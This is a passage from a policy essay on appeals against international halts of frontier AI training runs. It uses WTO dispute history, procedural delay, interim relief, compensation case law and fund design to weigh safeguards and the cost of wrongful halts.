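The EU has both complied with rulings and blocked them. After Indonesia won part of a case about EU rules on palm oil in biofuels, the EU let the ruling become binding and changed its rules in April 2026, according to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. By then Indonesia had asked for permission to retaliate, which may have encouraged the EU to comply. But in November 2025 the EU had appealed another Indonesian victory, about steel duties, to the WTO's empty Appellate Body. It believed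 the panel had made serious legal errors and blamed Indonesia for turning down arbitration, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026).

Arbitration did not guarantee quick compliance either. In February 2026, more than three years after the award on frozen fries, Colombia was still working to comply with it.

Governments that won before a panel also looked for ways to act when an appeal blocked the ruling. After India and Indonesia appealed rulings in Brazil's favour on sugar and chicken, Brazil passed a law in May 2022 that allows it to retaliate without waiting for the WTO. The EU has a similar law, and advisers to the Japanese government recommended one in June 2022, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Can Brazil's WTO Complaint on the Section 301 Tariffs Avoid Being Undermined* (2026) explains that Brazil must give 60 days'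 notice and that its retaliation may not exceed the harm it suffered.

If an appeal let one country's developer keep training, rival governments might respond by restarting their own halted runs. This would put more potentially dangerous models into training, whereas retaliation in a trade dispute puts pressure on the government that is blocking the ruling.

Blocked appeals may also have discouraged governments from bringing cases. Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, note that 2022 had the fewest new WTO disputes ever and think the empty Appellate Body must be part of the reason. But Robert Howse, a trade lawyer, argued in IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that governments still trusted the panels and kept bringing them disputes. New complaints rose in 2025 to their highest number since 2019 (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026).

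Appeals to gain time could be more or less common over training halts than over trade disputes. A government that wants to protect its steelmakers needs to block a ruling for years, while the developer in the invented case needs only 60 days, which it could get from an ordinary, working court. But an appeal that will never end is more tempting than one that a tribunal will decide in three months, so the WTO figures probably overstate how many states would appeal to a working AI tribunal. A government might also accept a halt because it believes the trigger finding and does not want its own developer to finish a dangerous model, a reason that doesn't arise in disputes about steel or solar panels.

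### Delay by the authority or a rival

If the halt stays in force during the appeal, the authority can get what it wants by delaying the ruling. It could ask for extensions, hand over test results late or insist on a lengthy security check for the developer's experts. It doesn't pay for the idle chips, and a late ruling spares it the embarrassment of being overruled while people still care about the model.

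A long appeal could leave the frozen checkpoint almost worthless. The computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. If both trends held, competitors could match the model for about a fifteenth of the original cost by the end of a typical EU annulment action. By then, the developer's idle chips would have cost it more than $14 billion. The developer would probably abandon the run and the appeal long before that, leaving the authority's finding untested.

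Rival states have an even stronger motive to prolong an appeal. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier example of two developers, a mistaken halt on the leader alone turned its ten-day lead into an 80-day deficit. If the rival's government could extend the appeal from 90 days to 180, the deficit would grow to 170 days.

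The rival would have many opportunities to delay the appeal. If it was a party to the case, it could object to judges, demand new tests or raise questions of jurisdiction that the tribunal had to answer first. If it helped to govern the tribunal, it could hold up the budget or the appointment of technical experts. Each step might look reasonable, which would make deliberate delay hard to prove.

A request for interim relief might not help a developer much. Of the 39 such requests that the EU's General Court closed in 2025, it granted one, in a dispute over a public contract, dismissed 28, and closed the other ten without doing either. Many of the 28 applicants may have had weak cases. Still, a developer would be taking a large risk if it relied on a similar court to protect it during a slow appeal.

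In the worst case, the tribunal that hears appeals has no judges. This happened to the WTO's Appellate Body, which emptied gradually from 2017 as its members' terms ended, until the last one left in 2020, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* by Japan's trade ministry, METI. Appointments need the consent of every WTO member, so a single member could empty the body by refusing. In June 2025 the United States blocked a proposal from 130 members to start filling the seats, and a year later it did so for the 98th time, according to Moroses (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*.

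At the WTO, the empty Appellate Body helps governments that have lost before a panel. If an AI agreement kept halts in force during appeals, an empty tribunal would help whoever wanted the halt to last. The developer would still have the right to appeal, but nobody could rule on the appeal, and the halt would become permanent without anyone having to defend the tests.

If halts stayed in force during appeals, an empty tribunal would make them permanent. A state with no developer near the threshold would have the least to lose, since these halts would fall mainly on its rivals. A leading AI state would be more careful, because its own developers might need the tribunal later. If appeals lifted halts automatically, their positions would reverse, and the leading state would gain from an empty tribunal because it could appeal any halt and never face a ruling.

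A state might also block appointments without intending to affect any particular halt. The United States has long accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers by reviewing facts and ruling on questions it didn't need to answer. Some of those complaints may be fair, but blocking appointments holds up pending appeals whatever the reason.

There is less evidence that winners deliberately prolong appeals than that losers use them to block rulings. Croatia waited 567 days under the Kyoto Protocol, but nothing suggests anyone planned the delay. Even so, the WTO's experience shows that one determined state can stop a tribunal from working, and an AI agreement that required consensus to appoint judges would be just as vulnerable.

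### Which safeguards check whose delay

Four safeguards could reduce the gains from delay. Most of them restrain only one side, and they work differently if the tribunal has no judges.

| Safeguard | Whose delay it checks | Result if the tribunal has no judges |
|---|---|---|
| The appellant must show a good case before the halt lifts | The appellant's | The halt stays in force |
| The appellant pays for an abusive appeal | The appellant's | Nobody can impose the payment |
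| The suspension expires after a set time | The appellant's | The halt returns and stays in force |
| The halt lapses unless someone renews it | The authority's and rivals' | The halt ends unless someone renews it |

A check on the merits would stop a state from lifting a halt by filing an appeal with no substance, which Article 86 of the Chicago Convention now allows. A lenient check would catch few weak appeals. Pfizer, Microsoft and Amazon all met the EU's requirement to raise a serious dispute but later lost, at least on the main points. A stricter check would catch more weak appeals but take longer, and the authority would gain from delaying it because the halt would stay in force until the judge decided.

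Charging for abusive appeals deters them only if the expected charge is larger than the gain. A hopeless appeal in the invented case is worth $280 million. If the tribunal recognised half of such appeals as abusive, the penalty would have to exceed $560 million to make filing unprofitable. If the appellant could drag out the case until day 220, the penalty would have to exceed $2.3 billion. A charge for each day of training during a failed appeal would reflect the length of the delay better than a fixed fine. But judges may be reluctant to call a government's appeal abusive, and a charge on every failed appeal would also discourage states with reasonable but uncertain cases.

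**A suspension that expires** gives the appellant a reason to hurry. If the appeal lifted the halt for 30 days, the developer in the invented case could train until day 70 and would then have to stop with 30 days of training left. The suspension has to be shorter than the remaining training, or the developer could finish before it expires. The developer could also get around a limit in days by adding chips, which Epoch AI believes can be done mid-run with some engineering effort. If it doubled its chips on day 40, it could finish by day 70. The agreement should therefore limit the amount of computing the developer may use during the suspension. Once the suspension expires, the halt resumes and delay again helps the authority.

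**A halt that lapses** unless renewed puts pressure on the authority to act before it expires. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a similar thirty-day limit on emergency changes to its compute thresholds. For a halt, the effect depends on who can renew it. Renewal may become a formality if the authority can do it alone, but if every member of a council must agree, the appellant's own government can refuse and let its developer resume training on day 70.

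At the WTO, a single government can block an appointment to the Appellate Body but not a panel report that nobody appeals. A majority vote to renew a halt, based on a new test of the checkpoint, would prevent either side from winning just by refusing to act. The vote would not settle whether the halt was justified, though, and a council of governments might vote according to who was ahead in AI.

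Judges still have to decide that question, so an agreement should provide for replacements before any dispute begins. In the arbitration scheme that some WTO members created in 2020, the participants choose a standing pool of ten arbitrators, who take cases in rotation. By February 2026 the scheme covered 58 WTO members and close to 60 percent of world trade, according to the EEAS statement. The United States has not joined, and the scheme cannot bind a government that stays out. An AI agreement could avoid that weakness by creating a reserve panel and naming its first judges in the treaty that every member signs.

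## Whether money can repair a wrongful halt

Even a fully staffed tribunal will sometimes keep a halt in force for months and then rule that it was a mistake. An agreement could keep the chips off during the appeal and provide compensation for the lost time if the appellant wins. EU judges already reason this way when they refuse to suspend an order because the company can sue for damages later. If payment put the appellant back where it would have been without the halt, there would be little reason to let training continue before the ruling.

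### What a halted day costs

In the invented case, each idle day costs $20 million. Developers don't publish this figure for real training runs, but data centre costs and chip rental prices give a range.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. In November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 824. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects figures on what a megawatt costs to build and what tenants pay for it. The table applies these figures to a site the size of Abilene, assuming the training run uses the whole site.

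| Way of valuing the capacity | Per megawatt per year | Per day for 824 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $19–26 million |
| Rent on contracts of five years or more | $9.7–18.7 million | $22–42 million |
| Rent on three-year contracts | More than $20 million | More than $45 million |
| Rent on contracts of three to six months | About $40 million | About $90 million |

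The assumed $20 million is at the low end. It roughly covers a day's depreciation on such a site, but not electricity, staff or interest. A developer that had to rent the same capacity for a few months would pay more than four times as much. The conversions are rough because some figures include all the power a site draws and others include only the power that reaches the computers.

Individual contracts support the same conclusion. According to SpaceX's June 2026 filing, Google pays the company $920 million a month, or about $30 million a day, for capacity that includes about 110,000 Nvidia chips. The number of chips a given sum can rent depends heavily on their type. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly price in late November at $9.52 for Nvidia's B200 and $2.95 for the older H100. At those prices, $20 million a day would rent about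 88,000 B200s or 282,000 H100s.

A fixed daily payment would soon be out of date because the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. An agreement would do better to tie the payment to the number of halted chips and a published rental price.

### What the chips could earn meanwhile

During a halt, the chips could still run finished models for the developer's customers or for another company, and that income would reduce the loss.

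SpaceX has done this on a large scale. Slow links and mismatched chips made it hard to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites, so SpaceX rented it to Anthropic instead (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $41 million a day, under a contract that also covers capacity at a second site. In its share prospectus, SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from idle computing capacity (IT之家, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026).

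A 90-day halt would free the chips for about as long as the best-paid contracts last. But a halted developer would probably get less than the market price for them, because its tenants could only run finished models and inspectors would have to watch them. The developer also wouldn't know when it would need the chips back. If it rented them out on 90 days' notice, as in SpaceX's contracts, and gave notice when it won its appeal on day 130, it could not resume training until day 220.

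Demand may be weakening too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in November 2026, and Parekh reported that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers told the same outlet that some AI start-ups had more servers than they could use. But EconoTimes recorded weekly price rises for three of the four Nvidia chips it tracked. If the authority halted ten runs at once, ten large clusters would come onto the market in the same week, and rents would very probably fall.

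The next table assumes that a developer needs two weeks to move its chips to permitted work.

| Use of the chips during a 90-day halt | Income | Remaining loss | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.8 billion | $20 million |
| Permitted work at $10 million a day | $760 million | $1.04 billion | $11.6 million |
| Permitted work at $20 million a day | $1.52 billion | $280 million | $3.1 million |

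For a developer allowed to do other work, $10 million a day seems a better estimate than $20 million, but it is still incomplete. The developer could have rented out its chips before the halt and chose to train instead, so it presumably expected to gain more from the finished model than from the rent.

A developer that rents its chips must keep paying for them during a halt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't give notice on its SpaceX capacity before January 2027, and that the notice period is 90 days. In the invented case, if the developer had the same notice period and gave notice on the day of the halt, it would stop paying on day 130. By the time it won its appeal, it would have no chips on which to finish the run.

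### Losses that are hard to price

Money is a poor remedy when a developer loses its lead over competitors because of a wrongful halt, since the loss is hard to value. A tribunal would have to work out which customers would have chosen the developer's model, how long they would have stayed, and whether competitors would have caught up anyway. The developer's estimate and the authority's could easily differ by billions of dollars, and the tribunal would have little evidence for choosing between them.

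Staff losses are somewhat easier to address with money. Researchers with no models to train may leave, but the developer can pay them to stay and claim the cost. If they leave anyway, compensation can cover the search for replacements but can't take back the knowledge they now use at a rival.

For a state, a lead in AI may matter mainly for military or political reasons. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it spends $1.8 billion in a little over two hours. If Washington appealed because it feared losing ground to China, compensation on that scale would hardly change its mind.

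Extra computing power could make up some of the lost time. Suppose the authority rented enough chips to double the winning developer's supply. The remaining 60 days of training would take about 30, if the extra chips worked at full efficiency, and the model would be ready on day 160 instead of day 190. The rival in the earlier example finished on day 110, so the developer would be 50 days behind instead of 80. At $20 million a day, the extra chips would cost $600 million. The authority would also need to arrange the supply in advance, and the developer would need an engineering team able to expand a training run halfway through.

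### Undertakings, bonds and public authorities

A company that asks an English court for a temporary injunction before trial must normally give an undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to pay for the harm if the order turns out to be unjustified. White & Case's *FSA not required to compensate banks for damages* (2013) explains that public authorities enforcing the law don't generally have to make this promise.

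The leading case began in December 2010, when the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, obtained an order freezing the assets of Sinaloa Gold and another company. It alleged they were promoting the sale of Sinaloa shares without authorisation or an approved prospectus. Barclays, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing, wanted the regulator to promise to cover the losses of outsiders such as banks. The UK Supreme Court refused to require that promise in *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013).

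UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* notes that English public law has no general duty to compensate people for action taken under a statute. A judge can still require a public authority to give an undertaking to pay compensation if the circumstances justify it. A halt that cost a law-abiding developer $1 billion might justify one, but the developer would have to show that it did.

American law gives public bodies a similar advantage. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who obtains a preliminary injunction to provide security, usually a bond, to cover the losses of a party that the court wrongly restrained. The federal government is exempt. The judge sets the amount of the security, and the restrained party usually can't recover more than that, so a $1 million bond would cover only a thousandth of a $1 billion loss.

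A bond has an advantage over a promise because the money is set aside before anyone knows who will win. An AI agreement could require a deposit for any halt lasting more than, for example, two weeks, and increase it as the appeal went on. The source of the money would matter, since a small authority could not deposit $10 million a day from its own budget.

According to the text on droit-bilingue.ch, the Swiss liability rule mentioned earlier also covers an official's decision to remove the suspensive effect of an appeal, but only if the decision was arbitrary. In Swiss law, "arbitrary" means plainly untenable, not just wrong. If competent inspectors halted a run because of a test that later proved misleading, the developer would get nothing.

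The Swiss liability for delay is more useful. Suppose an AI tribunal had to decide on suspension within 14 days and took 44 without a good reason. Liability for the extra 30 days would be $300 million at the lower daily rate. That would give governments a reason to appoint enough judges.

### Why Schneider Electric received €50,000

In principle, EU law goes further than English or American law. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage its institutions cause. But a claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the claimant, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. The French electrical company Schneider spent years trying to meet those conditions.

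According to Poto's *Schneider Electric SA v. Commission*, Schneider notified the European Commission in February 2001 of its plan to bid for all the publicly held shares in its competitor Legrand. It had bought nearly all of them by the time the Commission prohibited the merger that October. The Commission then ordered Schneider to separate the companies. Schneider arranged to sell Legrand, but in October 2002, before the sale took effect, the EU's lower court annulled both decisions. The Commission reopened its inquiry, and Schneider, doubting that it would get approval, let the sale go ahead in December.

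Schneider sued for about €1.66 billion. In July 2007 the lower court ruled that the Commission had seriously breached the company's right to be heard on the objections to the merger. Arnold & Porter's *Schneider Electric v Commission* (2007) called the ruling the first award of damages to a firm whose merger the Commission had unlawfully blocked. The court didn't accept that the Commission had caused Schneider to lose the merger, since the Commission might have prohibited it even after a fair procedure. But Schneider had needed to delay the sale of Legrand by about four months while it waited for the court. Rodriguez (2007) explains that the buyer paid less because Legrand might lose value during the delay.

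The court awarded Schneider two-thirds of that loss and left an expert to calculate it. Schneider had to bear the rest because it had bought Legrand before knowing whether the Commission would approve. Bruxelles2's *Indoor market* (2007) put the loss at €400 million or more and raised the question of where the EU would find the money.

In *Commission v Schneider Electric* (2009), the European Court of Justice set aside the compensation a lower court had awarded Schneider for the reduced sale price. It reasoned that the Commission had not directly caused the loss, because Schneider had chosen to complete the sale when it could have waited for the Commission's new decision. Schneider could recover only the cost of taking part in the reopened merger procedure. According to the order on Lexploria, a legal database, the court later set that amount at €50,000, or about €30 for every €1 million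 Schneider had claimed.

A halted developer would have to make similar choices. During a 90-day appeal it might abandon the run, start a better one or give up rented chips. Under the reasoning in *Schneider*, each of those decisions could break the causal link between the halt and the developer's losses, which would end the claim. The developer would then best protect its claim by keeping everything idle during the appeal, although this would also be the most expensive option.

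The requirement of a serious breach is another obstacle. The Commission's error towards Schneider was procedural. The British travel company MyTravel also won the annulment of a decision blocking a merger, but because the Commission's economic analysis was badly flawed. In 2008 the lower court refused it any damages, holding that those errors were not serious enough. Mistakes in testing an AI model would be more like the errors in MyTravel's case than the one in Schneider's.

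These cases weaken the European argument for refusing suspension, because a company that claims damages later may well get nothing. If an AI agreement copied the European test for suspension without a better rule on compensation, developers would be relying on a remedy that seldom works.

An agreement could avoid most of these problems by fixing a daily rate of compensation. An appellant that won would receive, for example, $10 million for each day of the halt, without having to prove serious fault or trace the effects of its own decisions. Some developers would get too much and others too little, but they would know the amount in advance and could borrow against it.

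### Who pays for an international body's mistake

WTO remedies include no money for past harm, so they offer no model for compensating for a wrongful halt. Other international bodies could in principle owe compensation, but national courts usually can't order these bodies to pay because treaties and national laws give them immunity.

United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN relied on its immunity and refused the victims' claims, and in 2016 an American appeals court held that the victims could not sue it. The UN then apologised and proposed a $400 million programme for Haiti, but it left governments to contribute voluntarily, and they gave only a small fraction of the money.

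In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that international organisations covered by a 1945 law have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activity. An order to stop training would be regulation, so a developer probably couldn't use this exception to sue.

Even without immunity, the authority might not be able to pay compensation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. A wrongful 90-day halt costing $10 million a day would come to $900 million, about twice that budget. Member states don't automatically pay an organisation's debts. The International Tin Council, which governments had created to stabilise tin prices, collapsed in 1985 owing about £900 million. Britain's highest court held that creditors could not recover the money from the council's member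 states, which eventually settled for £182.5 million.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to set out general rules in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation that breaches an international obligation must make full reparation, including for lost profits that the claimant can establish. Members should give the organisation the means to pay, as far as its rules require. But a member is not liable merely for belonging to the organisation, unless it accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it.

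The articles are not a treaty, and some of them are based on little practice. They would also leave many wrongful halts without compensation. If the authority follows its procedures and relies on a reasonable test, it may breach no obligation, even if the model passes a later test and the appellant wins. The treaty would have to create a separate duty to pay in such cases.

The law of the sea offers a closer model for an AI agreement. Annex III of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the International Seabed Authority liable to mining contractors for the actual damage its wrongful acts cause, with compensation reduced if the contractor contributed. Liability still depends on a wrongful act, but a contractor can bring its claim before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an independent court where the Authority can't plead immunity.

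Members could also set up a fund. Suppose the authority orders two contested halts a year, each lasts 90 days, and one in five is wrongful. At $10 million a day, the fund would pay out an average of $360 million a year. Ten frontier developers each using $20 million of computing a day would together spend $73 billion a year, so a 0.5 percent levy on that spending would cover the average cost.

If the authority mistakenly halted all ten runs for 90 days, the fund would owe $9 billion, or 25 times its average annual payments. It would need a guarantee from member states or a limit on each payout to cover this. A levy on developers seems fairer than a charge on every government, because most countries have no frontier developer and would otherwise subsidise American and Chinese companies. But a fund guaranteed by only two governments would be vulnerable if either refused to pay.

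### How payment changes the incentives

An authority that has to pay for its mistakes may hesitate to order a halt it should order. Solicitors Journal's *FSA did not need to cover third party losses from freezing injunction* reports that Lord Mance, in the Sinaloa case, expected a public authority to be more reluctant to give an undertaking at the earliest stage, before the other side is told of the application. At that stage, an AI authority would also know least about a model and might most need to act.

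If the payments come from the authority's own budget, it has a financial reason to avoid halting dangerous runs. One wrongful halt could leave it unable to pay its inspectors, while a wrongful release would cost it nothing immediately. A separate fund removes most of that pressure, but it also removes the financial penalty for careless testing. Charging the authority a small share of each payment, perhaps 1 percent, would keep some of that penalty. For a 90-day halt at the lower daily rate, the charge would be $9 million. The charge should be small enough that no inspector would leave a dangerous run alone to avoid it.

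Governments that guarantee the fund could still press the authority to avoid expensive halts, or they might equally become too relaxed about halts. A judge who knows that the developer will be compensated has less reason to examine weak evidence closely, and under the error-cost formula, only losses that money cannot repair would count against the halt. Prompt hearings would still be important even if compensation were generous.

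Payment could also encourage reckless training. If a developer knows it will receive $20 million for each halted day, it has less reason to run its own tests early or stay well below the threshold. If it can also earn $10 million a day from permitted work, it profits from the halt whenever its chips are worth less than $30 million a day. A developer whose training run is going badly might even welcome a mistaken halt.

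A rate slightly below the expected net loss would remove most of this temptation. The rate should not depend on what the developer earns during the halt, because deducting all of those earnings from the payment would leave the developer no reason to use its chips. The fund could reduce the payment if the developer had hidden test results or ignored warnings, much as the EU court held Schneider responsible for a third of its loss.

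Compensation should also depend on why the appellant won. A developer whose model was safe has a strong claim. If a developer wins only because the authority lacked jurisdiction, full payment might reward it for training a dangerous model. A government would object that an authority acting outside its powers should pay like anyone else. One compromise would be to cover the developer's direct costs in such cases but not its lost profits.

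None of these arrangements can repair the opposite mistake, lifting a halt that should have stayed in force. A developer that trains during a failed appeal can promise to pay for whatever its model does, but it can pay no more than its assets and insurance allow. American nuclear operators jointly provide about $16 billion of cover for a reactor accident, one of the largest such arrangements in the world. That would cover less than 0.2 percent of the cost of the $10 trillion catastrophe assumed earlier, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay. A bond could still cover smaller damage, such as repairs to foreign computer systems that the model had broken into, so a judge who lifts a halt should normally require one.
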